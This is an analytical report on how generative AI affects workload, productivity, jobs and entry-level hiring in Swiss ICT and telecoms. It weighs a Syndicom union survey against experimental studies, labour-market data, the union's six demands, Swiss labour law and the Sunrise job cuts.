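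Call-centre workers seem to take a similar view. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people in telecoms call centres in the United Kingdom and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, asking about software that helps assign, monitor and assess their work. The workers had clear concerns about new technology, but tended to "see through" it and trace their problems to the company's culture, its business model and their relationship with managers. Of these studies, this one is the most comparable to the Syndicom survey's contact centres because it covers the same kind of work in the same industry. However, the UK and Greek centres rely heavily on low-wage labour, so conditions in Switzerland may be better.

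Employers can monitor technicians too. Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI* quotes Leblanc, a Canadian union official, who said that telecoms companies use AI to track technicians' movements and measure how long they spend on tasks. He was campaigning for limits on such monitoring, and his statement does not establish how many companies do this. But it shows how an employer could see the time saved on a task without the technician discussing it with her team leader.

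Some companies have limited what they record about individuals. O'Brady and his colleagues examined cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor only whole teams. He said managers often agreed with this rule because it encouraged professionalism and reduced the costs of unhealthy work. He also knows of a union agreement that forbids using keyword searches to track calls.

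## Experiments, working-time data and labour-market records

Employees who say AI saves them time may misjudge how much, and interviewing a few dozen of them does not correct the error. Several research teams have therefore compared people who had an AI tool with similar people who did not, often using records that office software keeps automatically. Others have estimated how AI changes working time across a country, or tracked unemployment and job advertisements in the occupations where AI could do the most work.

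### Support agents with an AI assistant

Contact centres are good places to measure work because their software logs every conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used logs from a large American software company. The company's 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat.

The company introduced a tool that read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It gave the tool to 1,636 agents in stages, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to attend a training session, and places were scarce, so members of the same team started in different months. Researchers could therefore compare the change in agents' results after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers decided who went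 first, which could distort the comparison, but a small pilot in which the company picked agents at random gave similar results.

| | Before | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | 3.7 minutes shorter (8.5%) |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | 0.37 more (15%) |
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | 0.30 more (15%) |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82% | 1.3 points higher, which could be chance |

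Shorter chats explain only part of the increase in chats per hour. Agents can have several chats open at once, and the average number open is the number of chats per hour multiplied by the length of a chat in hours:

before: 2.4 × 43 / 60 ≈ 1.72

with the tool: 2.77 × 39.3 / 60 ≈ 1.81

If the agents had kept an average of 1.72 chats open, shorter chats would have let them take about 9% more chats per hour. The rest of the 15% increase came from having more chats open at once or waiting less between them. This rough calculation from published averages fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' conclusion that the tool helped agents multitask.

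Work intensity therefore rose, in the sense that agents did more in each hour. The company assigned customers to whichever agent was available, so anyone who finished early got the next customer. Agents also typically earned bonuses for meeting targets, usually for chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of take-home pay, which gave agents a good reason to fill the time they saved.

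Indirect evidence suggests that the agents' jobs improved. Customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer of the newer agents left. Agents can apparently handle more chats per hour while the chats become more pleasant. However, lower turnover is a weak measure of strain, because people also stay in stressful jobs, especially if their bonuses are rising.

The gains were uneven. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. Agents with more than a year in the job also solved no more problems per hour than before. One likely reason is that the tool was trained on the best agents' chats, so its suggestions added little to what they already knew. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a similar divide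 in how much agents relied on such a tool. The weakest fifth followed 39% of its suggestions and the strongest fifth 18%.

This matters for the Syndicom survey because most of its respondents had been with their employer for more than ten years. If experienced Swiss agents gain as little as experienced agents did in this study, that could help explain why fewer than half of the contact-centre respondents felt more productive. But the tool predates ChatGPT, and today's assistants draw on far more than one company's old chats, so they may help experts more.

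### Office workers with an early Copilot

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner experiment, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large companies gave some staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. A random draw decided which of the 7,137 participants received a licence, and the companies kept to that draw for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, so the results do not depend on participants' memory.

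The table shows hours per week. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| | Before | Effect of receiving a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Writing and editing in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

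The two effects differ because many people with a licence hardly used it. The licence turned about 36% of participants into regular users. If all of the savings came from them, they saved an average of 1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. Occasional users probably saved a little too, so the true figure for regular users is probably somewhat lower. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on the assumption that only regular users saved time.

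Participants answered about as many email conversations as before and did not complete significantly more documents, so there is no sign that they filled the saved time with more of the same work, as the support agents did. They may have spent it on something else, such as a customer visit, a new project or a longer break, but Microsoft's data cannot show this and don't include total working hours.

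Regular Copilot users spent about 50 minutes a week less on email outside working hours. The Berkeley researchers saw the opposite at the technology company they studied, where people sent instructions to AI tools in the evening. But those employees were doing new work with AI, whereas the Copilot data show only how long people spent on work they already did. The same person could therefore spend less time on email outside working hours and more time on new work with AI.

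Meetings probably stayed the same length because nobody can shorten a meeting alone, and the typical participant with a licence had just one close colleague who also had one. For the same reason, the experiment could hardly show whether managers would expect more once everyone used AI, as some of the Swiss interviewees feared. For that to happen, most of a team would need to have the tool for long enough to change what counts as normal.

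Participants in telecommunications used Copilot most, in 48% of weeks on average, compared with 27% in construction and manufacturing. Use varied much more between individual companies, from 6% to 75%. Participants' employers explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as how they had worked before. Differences in training or management may be the reason, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

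Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers. Random assignment and automatic records leave less room for bias than a questionnaire, but the company still chose which product to test and recruited businesses that wanted early access to it. The version they tested is more than two years old. Later tools can do more of the work themselves, so time savings today are probably larger. It is harder to guess whether workers still use the saved time for quiet, focused work.

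### Mental effort among developers

Neither experiment included a question about how hard people's work felt. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports on a small study that did, with 22 professional software developers. A second paper, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), appears to describe the same study and identifies the developers' employer as SAP, the German software company.

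On the first and last of four days, the developers worked on set tasks such as coding, finding errors and writing tests. After each task, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard six-question survey of factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. On the two days in between, they did their normal jobs and noted for every task whether they had used AI, how productive they had been and how much mental effort it had taken.

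The two parts of the study gave opposite results on workload. On the set tasks, developers reported a lower workload with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than without AI. This was true for both code completion and chat, although using the two together was more taxing than code completion alone. In their normal jobs, developers used AI for 120 of 445 tasks. They rated those tasks as more mentally demanding than the others, and themselves as more productive on them.

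For mental effort in normal work, the paper reports a test statistic of zero, which is possible only if the difference ran in the same direction for everyone compared. The published effect size fits a comparison of 21 people, and 21 of the 22 developers used AI in their normal work, so it seems that all 21 found their AI tasks more demanding. For productivity, a few developers differed in the opposite direction from the rest.

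This doesn't mean that AI made the tasks harder, because developers may turn to AI when a task is hard. Suppose a developer rates easy tasks 3 out of 10 for mental effort and hard ones 8, and uses AI only for the hard ones, which lowers them to 7. Her AI tasks then average 7 and her other tasks 3, even though AI made the hard tasks easier. The set tasks partly avoid this problem because the researchers chose them. But they are short and self-contained, so they leave out much of what can make AI tiring in a real project, such as checking whether its code fits thousands of lines that other people wrote.

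The same caution applies to the more intense work that frequent AI users reported in the Syndicom survey.

### Working time across a workforce

Experiments follow workers at participating companies, but *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by Bank of Korea economists Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, uses a representative survey of Korean workers. About 52% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and it reduced working time by an estimated 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

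Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. According to Suh and Oh, they took most of the gain as "on-the-job leisure", meaning time at work not spent working. The technician would have been in the same position if her team leader had kept her at four fault reports a day.

Suh and Oh's survey is the strongest evidence against the idea that saved time normally turns into more work. But it again relies on self-reports, and employees may notice a longer break more than extra output. Korean workplaces may also differ from Swiss ones in how closely managers monitor working time. Still, a representative survey is a better guide to the average worker than 30 interviews with daily users, and this one found that the average worker got some rest from using AI.

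Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied the use of AI chatbots at work in Denmark. Dillon and colleagues summarise their result as no measurable impact on earnings or hours of work, which makes it less likely that AI had generally lengthened working days by 2025.

However, people can work much faster in the same number of hours, as in the technician's case. Most employees' contracts fix their hours, so a change in pace would usually show up in how much they do, how many breaks they skip or how tired they are. The Danish result therefore doesn't contradict the 46% who said their work had become more intense.

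### Why exposure is not use

Labour-market researchers rarely know who uses AI at work, so they usually compare occupations by AI exposure, which measures how much of the work AI could do. *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, a KOF study of Switzerland by Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025), uses a measure that Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues developed for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

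It starts from a list of the tasks that make up each occupation and sorts them into four groups:

- E0: a language model saves little or no time.
- E1: a language model alone can at least halve the time.
- E2: a language model can halve the time, but only together with additional software.
- E3: the task needs abilities beyond text, such as processing images.

Tasks in E1 count fully, and those in E2 and E3 count half because companies would have to invest more to benefit. The exposure of an occupation is then

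β = (E1 + ½ × (E2 + E3)) / all tasks.

A hypothetical occupation with ten tasks, three in E1, four in E2 and three in E0, would score (3 + 4/2) / 10 = 0.5. Application programmers score 0.94, software developers 0.87 and caretakers 0. In the version that KOF used, another language model, GPT-4, sorted the tasks.

A score of 0.87 would imply large time savings if people used AI wherever they could. At least 74% of a software developer's tasks must be in E1, because a smaller share could not produce that score even if all the other tasks counted half. Halving the time for those tasks would cut her working time by about 37% if all tasks took equally long. In the Syndicom survey, only about half of the people who use AI for software development said it saved them any time.

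Ecoplan gives several reasons for such gaps. A tool may make mistakes or lack access to the company's data, the law may restrict its use, or a person may have to check everything it produces. Ecoplan also cites a 2026 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The study compared what language models could do in different occupations with what people used them for. Actual use was far below what was technically possible.

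The measure also gives the same score to tasks that AI takes away from people and tasks that AI helps them do better. It treats everyone in an occupation alike, so a software developer whose employer bans AI tools counts as just as exposed as one who supervises several AI agents.

### Unemployment and vacancies in exposed occupations

Kläui and Siegenthaler combined this measure with two sets of Swiss records. One covers everyone registered as unemployed at a job centre, by occupation and age. The other covers nearly all online job advertisements, which the data company x28 collects from company websites and job portals. They split occupations into three groups by exposure and compared how each group developed before and after autumn 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

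From 2010 to 2022, unemployment moved in much the same way in all three groups of occupations. By the year to August 2025, unemployment among people aged 20 to 49 had risen by about 27% in the most exposed third relative to the least exposed third. The effect was somewhat smaller for people over 50. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations fell by 38% relative to the least exposed.

Programmers, software developers and systems analysts had some of the largest increases in unemployment. The percentage increases are large partly because few of them were unemployed before. In October 2022, Switzerland had 701 software developers and 74 application programmers registered as unemployed. For general office clerks and sales agents, the difference from less exposed occupations was smaller or even negative. This is surprising if one expects AI to replace routine office work first and to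 support highly qualified specialists.

Comparing groups removes any change that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. It doesn't remove a shock that hits exposed occupations harder for reasons other than AI, as might have happened if technology companies hired too many developers during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Kläui and Siegenthaler point to 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when job advertisements in exposed occupations also did worse than those in other occupations. That gap was smaller and closed sooner, but AI chatbots cannot have caused it. The unemployment figures had no such earlier gap, which makes them more convincing than the job advertisements.

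They repeated the analysis with a measure closer to real use, the number of an occupation's tasks that people bring to the Claude chatbot. Unemployment rose 16.8% more in occupations with many such tasks than in those with few. The largest effects were for tasks in which people asked the chatbot to check or improve their own work, or developed something with it. These are the supportive uses that Syndicom's respondents mentioned most, so working with AI instead of handing work over to it may not protect an occupation. But the data come from one chatbot and American lists of tasks. Gains from AI in one occupation could also create jobs in another, which this comparison would miss or even count as a negative effect.

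The whole study compares exposed occupations with others, so it cannot measure AI's effect on total employment. If exposed occupations lost 1,000 jobs and others gained 1,000, the gap between them would grow while total employment stayed the same. Kläui and Siegenthaler therefore do not estimate how many jobs Switzerland has lost to AI. Employment rose by 7.4% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, and they consider it possible that AI contributed to the growth.

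None of this measures workload. A company that stops replacing developers who leave may give their work to those who stay, or it may simply have less work to do. But the records do show a gap in the Syndicom survey, which reached people with jobs, most of them experienced. It would have missed, for example, a 28-year-old developer who lost her job in 2025 and was still out of work.

### Junior vacancies

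Entry-level jobs have become the most contested part of the Swiss debate because of the effect on younger people. jobs.ch's *KI Report 2026* (2026), from the company behind three Swiss job portals, analysed 7.3 million advertisements from 2019 to 2025. The share of advertisements for entry-level positions was 32% lower in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2022. It fell much more in fields the report classes as exposed, including IT and telecoms.

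Two summaries changed the meaning of this figure. ICTjournal's *L’IA ferme-t-elle la porte des emplois de bureau aux jeunes diplômés suisses?* (2026) applied the 32% only to fields such as IT, marketing and finance, but jobs.ch gives it for the whole market. *KI vernichtet Jobs?* (2026), a reply from the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, described it as a fall in the *number* of entry-level advertisements.

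The share of job advertisements that are entry-level can fall by more or less than their number. Suppose 10 out of every 100 advertisements were for beginners, and that share fell by 32%, to 6.8%. If the total number of advertisements grew from 100 to 120, about 8.2 would be entry-level, a fall of 18%. If the total shrank to 80, about 5.4 would be entry-level, a fall of 46%. The share could also fall because companies advertise more senior jobs, even if the number of entry-level advertisements stays the same.

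jobs.ch argues that the growing gap doesn't look like a passing effect of the economic cycle, and that companies may need fewer juniors because AI can do data entry, simple analyses and first drafts. This is plausible, but the report offers no test that separates AI from other causes. It compares periods before and after 2023, and a great deal besides AI changed in between.

economiesuisse accepts that entry-level vacancies have fallen but blames mostly the economy, citing geopolitical uncertainty, protectionism and high costs in Switzerland. The wider job market has indeed been weak. Adecco Group's *Swiss Job Market Index Q2 2026* (2026) found that advertisements fell by 2.4% from the previous quarter and were practically unchanged from a year earlier, and it mentions energy prices and weak demand from abroad. But a general slump would not by itself explain why some occupations suffer so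 much more than others. According to kmu.admin.ch's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026), advertisements for sales, administrative and commercial jobs fell by 20% in 2025, while the market as a whole was down 4% in the fourth quarter compared with a year earlier.

Economiesuisse cites an analysis in which two American companies, Ramp and Revelio Labs, linked the AI spending of more than 21,000 US businesses to their staff numbers. Businesses that used AI intensively increased employment by about 10% in the two years after introducing it, and entry-level employment by about 12%. Economiesuisse concludes that AI creates additional jobs for beginners.

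That goes further than the data allow. A company that is gaining customers has money for AI and reasons to hire, so growth may lead to AI spending as well as the reverse. Even if AI did help these companies grow, they could have taken business from competitors who then cut jobs. Heavy users of AI could be hiring while the occupation as a whole shrinks, in which case the American and KOF results would both be correct. To find out, researchers would need to follow Swiss companies that use AI and those that don't, along with their workers.

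The two Swiss sources support the same conclusion about beginners in telecoms and IT. Neither proves that AI is the cause, but the long period of matching trends in KOF's data makes a purely cyclical explanation less plausible than economiesuisse suggests.

### Why Ecoplan gives no job forecast

Ecoplan declined to forecast jobs in the five industries because the early evidence conflicts. KOF found worse prospects in Swiss occupations exposed to AI. Anthropic's study found no systematic rise in unemployment in the American occupations that use AI most, although it found signs that companies were hiring fewer young people in them. PwC found that vacancies and advertised pay were still rising in many exposed occupations around the world. These studies cover different countries and years, and job advertisements do not directly measure employment.

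In a 2025 forecast, the consultancy BSS projected that Switzerland will need many more trained ICT specialists by 2033. BSS included no scenario for AI because it considered the effect too uncertain to estimate, so the forecast can't be used to show that AI will leave enough jobs.

Demand for AI skills is growing from a low base. ICTjournal's *Dans quelle mesure l'IA recompose le marché de l'emploi en Suisse?* (2026) reports that PwC counted about 25,000 Swiss job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2025, roughly 9,000 more than a year earlier. They made up 1.8% of all advertisements. Most were for people who use AI in an existing profession, so many are probably old jobs with a new requirement.

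Ecoplan could not have filled the gap with its own survey. It asked employees whether activities took less time, but the same time saving can leave a team at ten agents or cut it to eight, as the contact-centre example showed.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The experiments and surveys both show that AI saves time on work with text, and their estimates are closer than the headline numbers suggest. The 31% cut in email time covers one activity and only regular users, so it is not directly comparable with the 3.8% cut in working time. The average participant who received a Copilot licence saved 1.3 hours of email a week, about 3% of a 40-hour week. Most of the Swiss respondents who said AI made some tasks considerably faster could have been thinking of a saving of that size.

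The findings differ on what workers did with the time they saved. The support agents took on more customers, while the Korean workers kept much of the time for themselves. Copilot users gained longer stretches without email but showed no sign of producing more. The most likely explanation is who controls the flow of work. Support agents get their next customer from a queue, but many office workers decide when to start their next task, and their manager may never learn that they finished early.

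If this were the whole explanation, contact-centre staff should have reported more intense work than others in the Syndicom survey, but the share was highest in IT. The contact-centre group was small, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. People in IT may also add to their own workload, as employees at the company the Berkeley researchers studied did when they took on tasks that nobody had given them.

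There is little reason to think that AI has lengthened the average working day, but it could have done so for heavy users. An average can stay flat while some people work less and others work into the evening.

The evidence is weakest on strain, which a union most needs to know about. The large experiments counted chats, emails and hours. The one study here that asked people directly about mental effort during their tasks had 22 participants and lasted four days, too short for anyone to become exhausted or for a manager to raise a target. A company introducing a new AI tool could learn much more by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and asking every team about pace, breaks and stress before the rollout and six months later.

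## The union's claims and demands, and the employers' answers

### Syndicom's account of the study

Some of Syndicom's claims about the study go further than Ecoplan's figures. On its results page, Syndicom writes that requirements are "continually increasing" and that tasks are becoming more complex and demanding. In the task ratings, however, demands had stayed about the same in 61% of cases, risen in 20% and fallen in 11%. Demands rose more often than they fell, as Syndicom says higher up on the same page, but a one-time survey can't show a continual increase.

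The German word *Anforderungen* may explain part of the exaggeration. It can mean how difficult a task is or which abilities a job requires, and Ecoplan uses it in both senses. Far more respondents reported a change in the abilities required than in the difficulty of their tasks. For instance, 76% of those who could judge said that critical thinking had become more important. These answers could support the claim that requirements were rising, but not that tasks in general had become more demanding.

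Syndicom also claims that half of those surveyed find the increasing pressure to perform and adapt a burden. It doesn't explain where this figure comes from, and none of the published questions was about this burden. The figure closest to half is the 49% who more often do several tasks at once, but people can do that without feeling burdened. Two other statements are closer in meaning. About 43% feel pressed to deliver faster with AI, and about 33% are more often overwhelmed or stressed by technological change. The share who agreed with at least one of these two statements must be between 43% and 76%, so it could be half, but Ecoplan didn't publish it.

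According to Syndicom, respondents "point to a lack of transparent information", of legal and ethical guidelines, and of time and money for training. Ecoplan asked how important these things were, not whether they were missing. About 93% called clear legal and ethical limits important, and 60% said their company clearly regulates the use of AI. At least 53% therefore consider such limits important and say their company already has clear rules. In written comments, several respondents did ask for clearer communication and legal guidance, which partly supports Syndicom's claim.

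Syndicom writes in the introduction to its list of demands, *Forderungskatalog zu den Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz an Arbeitgebende in den ICT-Branchen*, that most employees in the ICT sector already use AI for their daily work. This is probably true, although the survey can't prove it and Ecoplan warns against projecting its results onto the whole workforce. Of the respondents, 86% use AI at least weekly. If the true share were only 50%, weekly users would have to be about six times as likely as other employees to answer the survey (0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.1), which is possible but unlikely.

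### The press reports

The "growing workload" in Swissinfo's English report has no basis in the survey and looks like a translation error. Corriere del Ticino's *Come l'IA sta modificando la giornata lavorativa degli impiegati ICT* (2026), apparently the Italian version of the same news agency report, instead mentions growing work *intensity*, which 46% of respondents noticed. Both versions also mention ever-increasing pressure, which has the same problem as "continually increasing" requirements. They correctly report that the effects are mixed and that AI has so far changed single activities more than whole occupations.

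Netzwoche also went beyond the survey when it named fear of job loss as a consequence of AI, but it was more careful in the rest of its article and mentioned that demands mostly stayed the same.

Swiss IT Magazine gave the most cautious summary of the three and told readers not to apply the results to the whole industry, but it got several details wrong. Ecoplan interviewed seven specialists and surveyed 87 managers. The magazine reported that Ecoplan based the questionnaire partly on talks with the 87 managers. In the survey, 52% of respondents felt more productive and 49% felt more confident, so between 1% and 49% felt both. The magazine wrote that more than half of respondents felt both.

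### Participation, relief and job protection

One of Syndicom's six demands of employers is "strong" participation rights for employees, their representatives and unions when companies introduce and use AI. Most respondents consider participation important, which supports the general idea, but how strong the rights should be is a political choice. The argument for co-decision is that an employer who only has to listen to objections can then ignore them. Employers could reply that co-decision would delay tools that many employees find useful.

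Syndicom's second demand is for job protection and fair working conditions. The union argues that work is becoming more intense and that employees need relief, such as shorter working hours. The 46% figure supports the claim that work is becoming more intense, at least for the people who answered, but Ecoplan didn't examine what would relieve the pressure.

Shorter hours can make work more intense if the workload stays the same. The technician from the earlier example fills an eight-hour day with six fault reports and her other duties. If her employer shortens the day to seven and a half hours but expects the same work, she has to work about 7% faster. With five reports instead of six, she would need seven hours and 20 minutes at her current pace, leaving ten minutes to spare. Syndicom doesn't say how much shorter the working day should be, whether pay should stay the same or who would do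 the work left over.

Syndicom also wants social plans to cover people who lose their jobs because of AI. A social plan sets out how a company will avoid dismissals or soften their effects, for instance through retraining or severance pay. Ecoplan didn't forecast job losses, but the demand doesn't depend on a forecast, because a social plan costs little if nobody loses their job. The demand would be harder to apply when a company reorganises, cuts costs and automates at the same time, because the company and the union could disagree in good faith about which job losses are due to AI. It would be simpler to give everyone the company dismisses the same support.

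### Employee data, training and a share of the gains

The third demand has the least support in the survey. Syndicom writes that AI makes increasing use of employees' personal data, and it wants collective agreements and company policies to set out employees' rights and employers' duties. Ecoplan's survey did not ask about such data, and only its interviews touch on the subject. This doesn't make the demand unreasonable, because employees often can't tell what software records about them, and even a survey that asked them could miss much of it. Information from employers about the systems they use would be better evidence.

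The survey supports the demand for training much better. Most respondents teach themselves by trying things out, and 40% want a fixed time budget for learning. Syndicom goes further and calls for a right to training, with enough working time and money. Under Switzerland's current Continuing Education Act, employers should encourage their employees' further training, but employees aren't entitled to a set number of hours.

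Such a right could take up more working time than AI saves. Two hours of learning a week is 5% of a 40-hour week, while Bank of Korea economists estimated that AI saved the average Korean worker 3.8% of working time. The learning could still save time overall if people needed the two hours for only a few months and worked faster afterwards. Syndicom especially wants to help apprentices and people starting their careers. The survey barely reached them, so the fall in entry-level job advertisements supports this part of the demand better than the survey does.

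Finally, Syndicom wants the productivity gains from AI to be shared fairly. About half of respondents feel more productive, but nobody measured how much more they produce or what their employers earn from it. What counts as fair is a value judgement. If the technician and her employer split equally the 80 minutes a day she saves on four reports, she would spend 40 minutes on a fifth report and have 40 minutes free. Her employer could object that it paid for the tool, or that competition forces it to pass the gain on to customers as lower prices. She could reply that she learned to use the tool partly in her own time.

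Employees could receive their share as higher pay, shorter hours, more training or a slower pace, but only some of these would reduce the strain Syndicom describes. Employees who were paid more to produce six reports a day would share in the gain, but their work would be just as intense.

### Who answers for AI errors

The demand about AI errors is the most specific of the six. Syndicom does not want companies to shift responsibility for these errors onto employees alone. An employee should be personally responsible only if she had three things:

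- enough time to check the AI's results
- the information she needed to check them
- a realistic chance of finding the error.

Syndicom wants collective agreements and company policies to contain clear rules on this.

Suppose the technician's AI tool names the wrong cable in a fault report, and a repair crew digs up the wrong street. She normally spends 40 minutes on each report, including ten on checking. If her team leader raises the target from six reports to seven in the same four hours, she has about 34 minutes for each. If she cuts six minutes from checking, she has only four left for it and could argue that she did not have enough time. She would lack the necessary information if she couldn't see the network measurements behind the draft. She would have no realistic chance to find the error if the tool sent the report to the crew before she had read it.

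The survey shows why employees might want such a rule. About a third of respondents check or correct AI results, and 44% are more often unsure whether results contain errors. But Ecoplan didn't ask whether employers blame or punish anyone for AI errors, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Article 321e of the Swiss Code of Obligations already limits employees' liability to damage they cause intentionally or through negligence. The care an employer can expect depends on factors such as the risks of the occupation, the training it requires, and the employee's abilities, as far as the employer knew or should have known about them. A court could probably take a lack of time for checking into account. Syndicom's rule would settle this in advance, and it could also cover consequences that rarely reach a court, such as a warning or a poor appraisal.

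The best argument for the rule is that an employer who chooses the tool, sets the pace and gains from faster work has little reason to leave time for checking if employees take the blame for mistakes. The main weakness is that almost any employee could say afterwards that she was short of time, and Syndicom doesn't say who would have to prove it. An agreement could deal with this by fixing a minimum checking time for certain kinds of work, which would also limit how many reports a team leader can ask for.

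Syndicom's English PDF, *AI-related demands regarding the impact of artificial intelligence*, omits this demand and lists only the other five. The German PDF and the English web page contain all six. The omission is probably an oversight, but it matters because the union also has members at Google and other international companies.

### What the companies said in Bern

Swisscom and Sunrise responded at the presentation in Bern, which Corriere del Ticino dates to Friday 4 September, three days before the union's press release. Swissinfo reports that Anne-Thérèse Morel of Swisscom said the group follows clear principles on data protection, ethics and governance, and invests in training, retraining and a socially sustainable transition. Andreas Gertsch of Sunrise stressed that employees need the freedom to experiment with new technology, and a critical mindset to assess the results and use them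 responsibly.

Neither company is reported to have accepted or rejected any particular demand. Their remarks come closest to the union's position on training, and neither mentioned shorter hours or a share of productivity gains. Neither seems to have published a detailed reply since.

Gertsch and Syndicom both want employees to check what AI produces, but they may disagree about what employers should provide in return. A critical mindset doesn't help an employee who has four minutes to check a report, and the freedom to experiment is of little use without time for it. Morel's description of Swisscom is plausible, since most respondents from large companies know of rules for AI, but the survey can't confirm it because Ecoplan didn't publish results for individual employers.

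All participants agreed that unions and employers need to work out shared rules through dialogue because there is no specific legislation. This agreement is modest, since a company can support dialogue and still refuse every demand. Syndicom would presumably want the results in a binding agreement.

### What the law gives employees now

The Participation Act (SR 822.14) lets employees elect representatives in companies with at least 50 staff. The employer must give them the information they need for their work and tell them at least once a year how the business is affecting jobs. The Act also gives them a say in health and safety, transfers of the business, mass dismissals and the choice of pension fund.

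New technology is not one of the four areas in which Swiss law gives employees participation rights. They may still get a say over an AI tool if it affects their health, for instance by raising the pace of work. Under Article 48 of the Labour Act, the employer must then hear them before deciding and give reasons if it overrides their objections, but it doesn't need their consent. Stronger participation rights would also cover tools that change people's tasks without an obvious effect on health, which could fall outside the current rules.

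Several laws restrict monitoring. Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Labour Act bans systems whose purpose is to monitor employees' behaviour at work. If a company needs a monitoring system for another reason, it must design and use it so that it doesn't harm employees' health or freedom of movement. Article 328b of the Code of Obligations allows employers to process data about employees only if the data concern their suitability for the job or are necessary for the employment contract. Under the Data Protection Act, organisations must generally tell people when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, and those people can ask for a person to review it.

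These rules leave many questions unsettled in contact centres. Software that analyses calls to find common customer complaints has a purpose other than watching staff. The same software could score how friendly each agent sounds, which comes much closer to monitoring behaviour. A collective agreement could specify which of these uses is allowed and who may see the scores.

Existing collective agreements in the ICT sectors go beyond the Participation Act, but they seem to contain little about AI. Sunrise emphasised flexibility when it announced its new agreement with Syndicom in October 2025, and it kept benefits such as working abroad and two days of paid voluntary work. Syndicom is now asking for specific clauses on employee data and AI errors, which suggests that existing agreements lack such clauses or that the union finds them too weak. Its first opportunity to negotiate them is at Swisscom,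 where the current agreement expires at the end of 2026.

Parliament is unlikely to fill the gap soon. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a general AI law like the European Union's. It wants to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing laws where necessary, and it asked for a draft by the end of 2026. The draft would then have to go through public consultation, parliament and possibly a referendum. The convention deals mainly with public authorities' use of AI, so it may change little for a telecoms technician. The EU's law treats AI that monitors or evaluates workers as high-risk, but Switzerland is not an EU member.

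### Job cuts at Sunrise and Swisscom

Two weeks after Syndicom published the study, Sunrise said it was considering cutting up to 450 of its roughly 2,900 full-time jobs. Swiss IT Magazine's *Sunrise vor Abbau von 450 Stellen* reports that the company planned to consult staff representatives and Syndicom first. The cuts would be the company's second round in a year.

| | January to February 2026 | September to October 2026 |
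|---|---|---|
| Jobs Sunrise considered cutting | Up to 190 | Up to 450 |
| Dismissals after consultation | 147 | 358 |
| Dismissals as a share of the jobs considered | 77% | 80% |

Hediger, in *Sunrise schliesst Konsultationsverfahren ab*, reports that Sunrise credits the consultation for the lower number in the autumn. The talks may not have saved 92 jobs, however, because the earlier figure of 450 counted job cuts and the 358 counts only dismissals. A company can also cut a job by leaving a vacancy unfilled. Swissinfo's *Swiss telecoms company Sunrise plans to cut 358 jobs* (2026) treats job cuts and dismissals as the same.

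The law required the consultation. Before a mass dismissal, an employer must let employees suggest ways to avoid it or reduce the number of people affected. A company with at least 250 staff that plans to dismiss 30 or more within 30 days must also negotiate a social plan. Syndicom could therefore make its demand on social plans in cases like this one.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the cuts. Sunrise said it wanted to reduce costs and concentrate on customer experience, its network and the quality of its operations, according to Swiss IT Magazine. Bilanz's *KI-Stellenabbau von Sunrise lässt Belegschaft zittern* (2026) links the cuts directly to greater use of AI and automation. Its example of saving with AI is an advertising campaign for Sunrise's low-cost brand, Yallo, that the company designed entirely with AI. It also reports that employees suspect another motive, because the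 chief executive's bonus depends on the share price and profit targets. One campaign can't explain hundreds of job cuts, and a company under pressure to raise profits might have cut jobs even without AI.

Sunrise largely spared its shops, sales and customer service, but this doesn't show whether AI was behind its job cuts. If AI were simply replacing the most routine work, customer service would probably have been cut early. However, Sunrise may have protected these jobs for commercial reasons, and AI may not affect the most routine work first. The KOF study found that unemployment rose more among programmers than among office clerks.

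Whatever the reason for job cuts, the people who stay could end up with more work. If Sunrise loses 358 of 2,900 full-time employees and the amount of work stays the same, each remaining employee has to do about 14% more (2,900 / 2,542 ≈ 1.14). AI could do some of the extra work, and Sunrise could drop some tasks. Staff representatives could ask in every consultation whether either will happen.

Sunrise dismissed 147 people in February, two months before the survey opened. Some respondents may have been thinking about their professional future because colleagues had just lost their jobs, even though the statement in the questionnaire referred to AI. The survey closed four months before the larger round of dismissals, so it can't show how employees reacted to that round.

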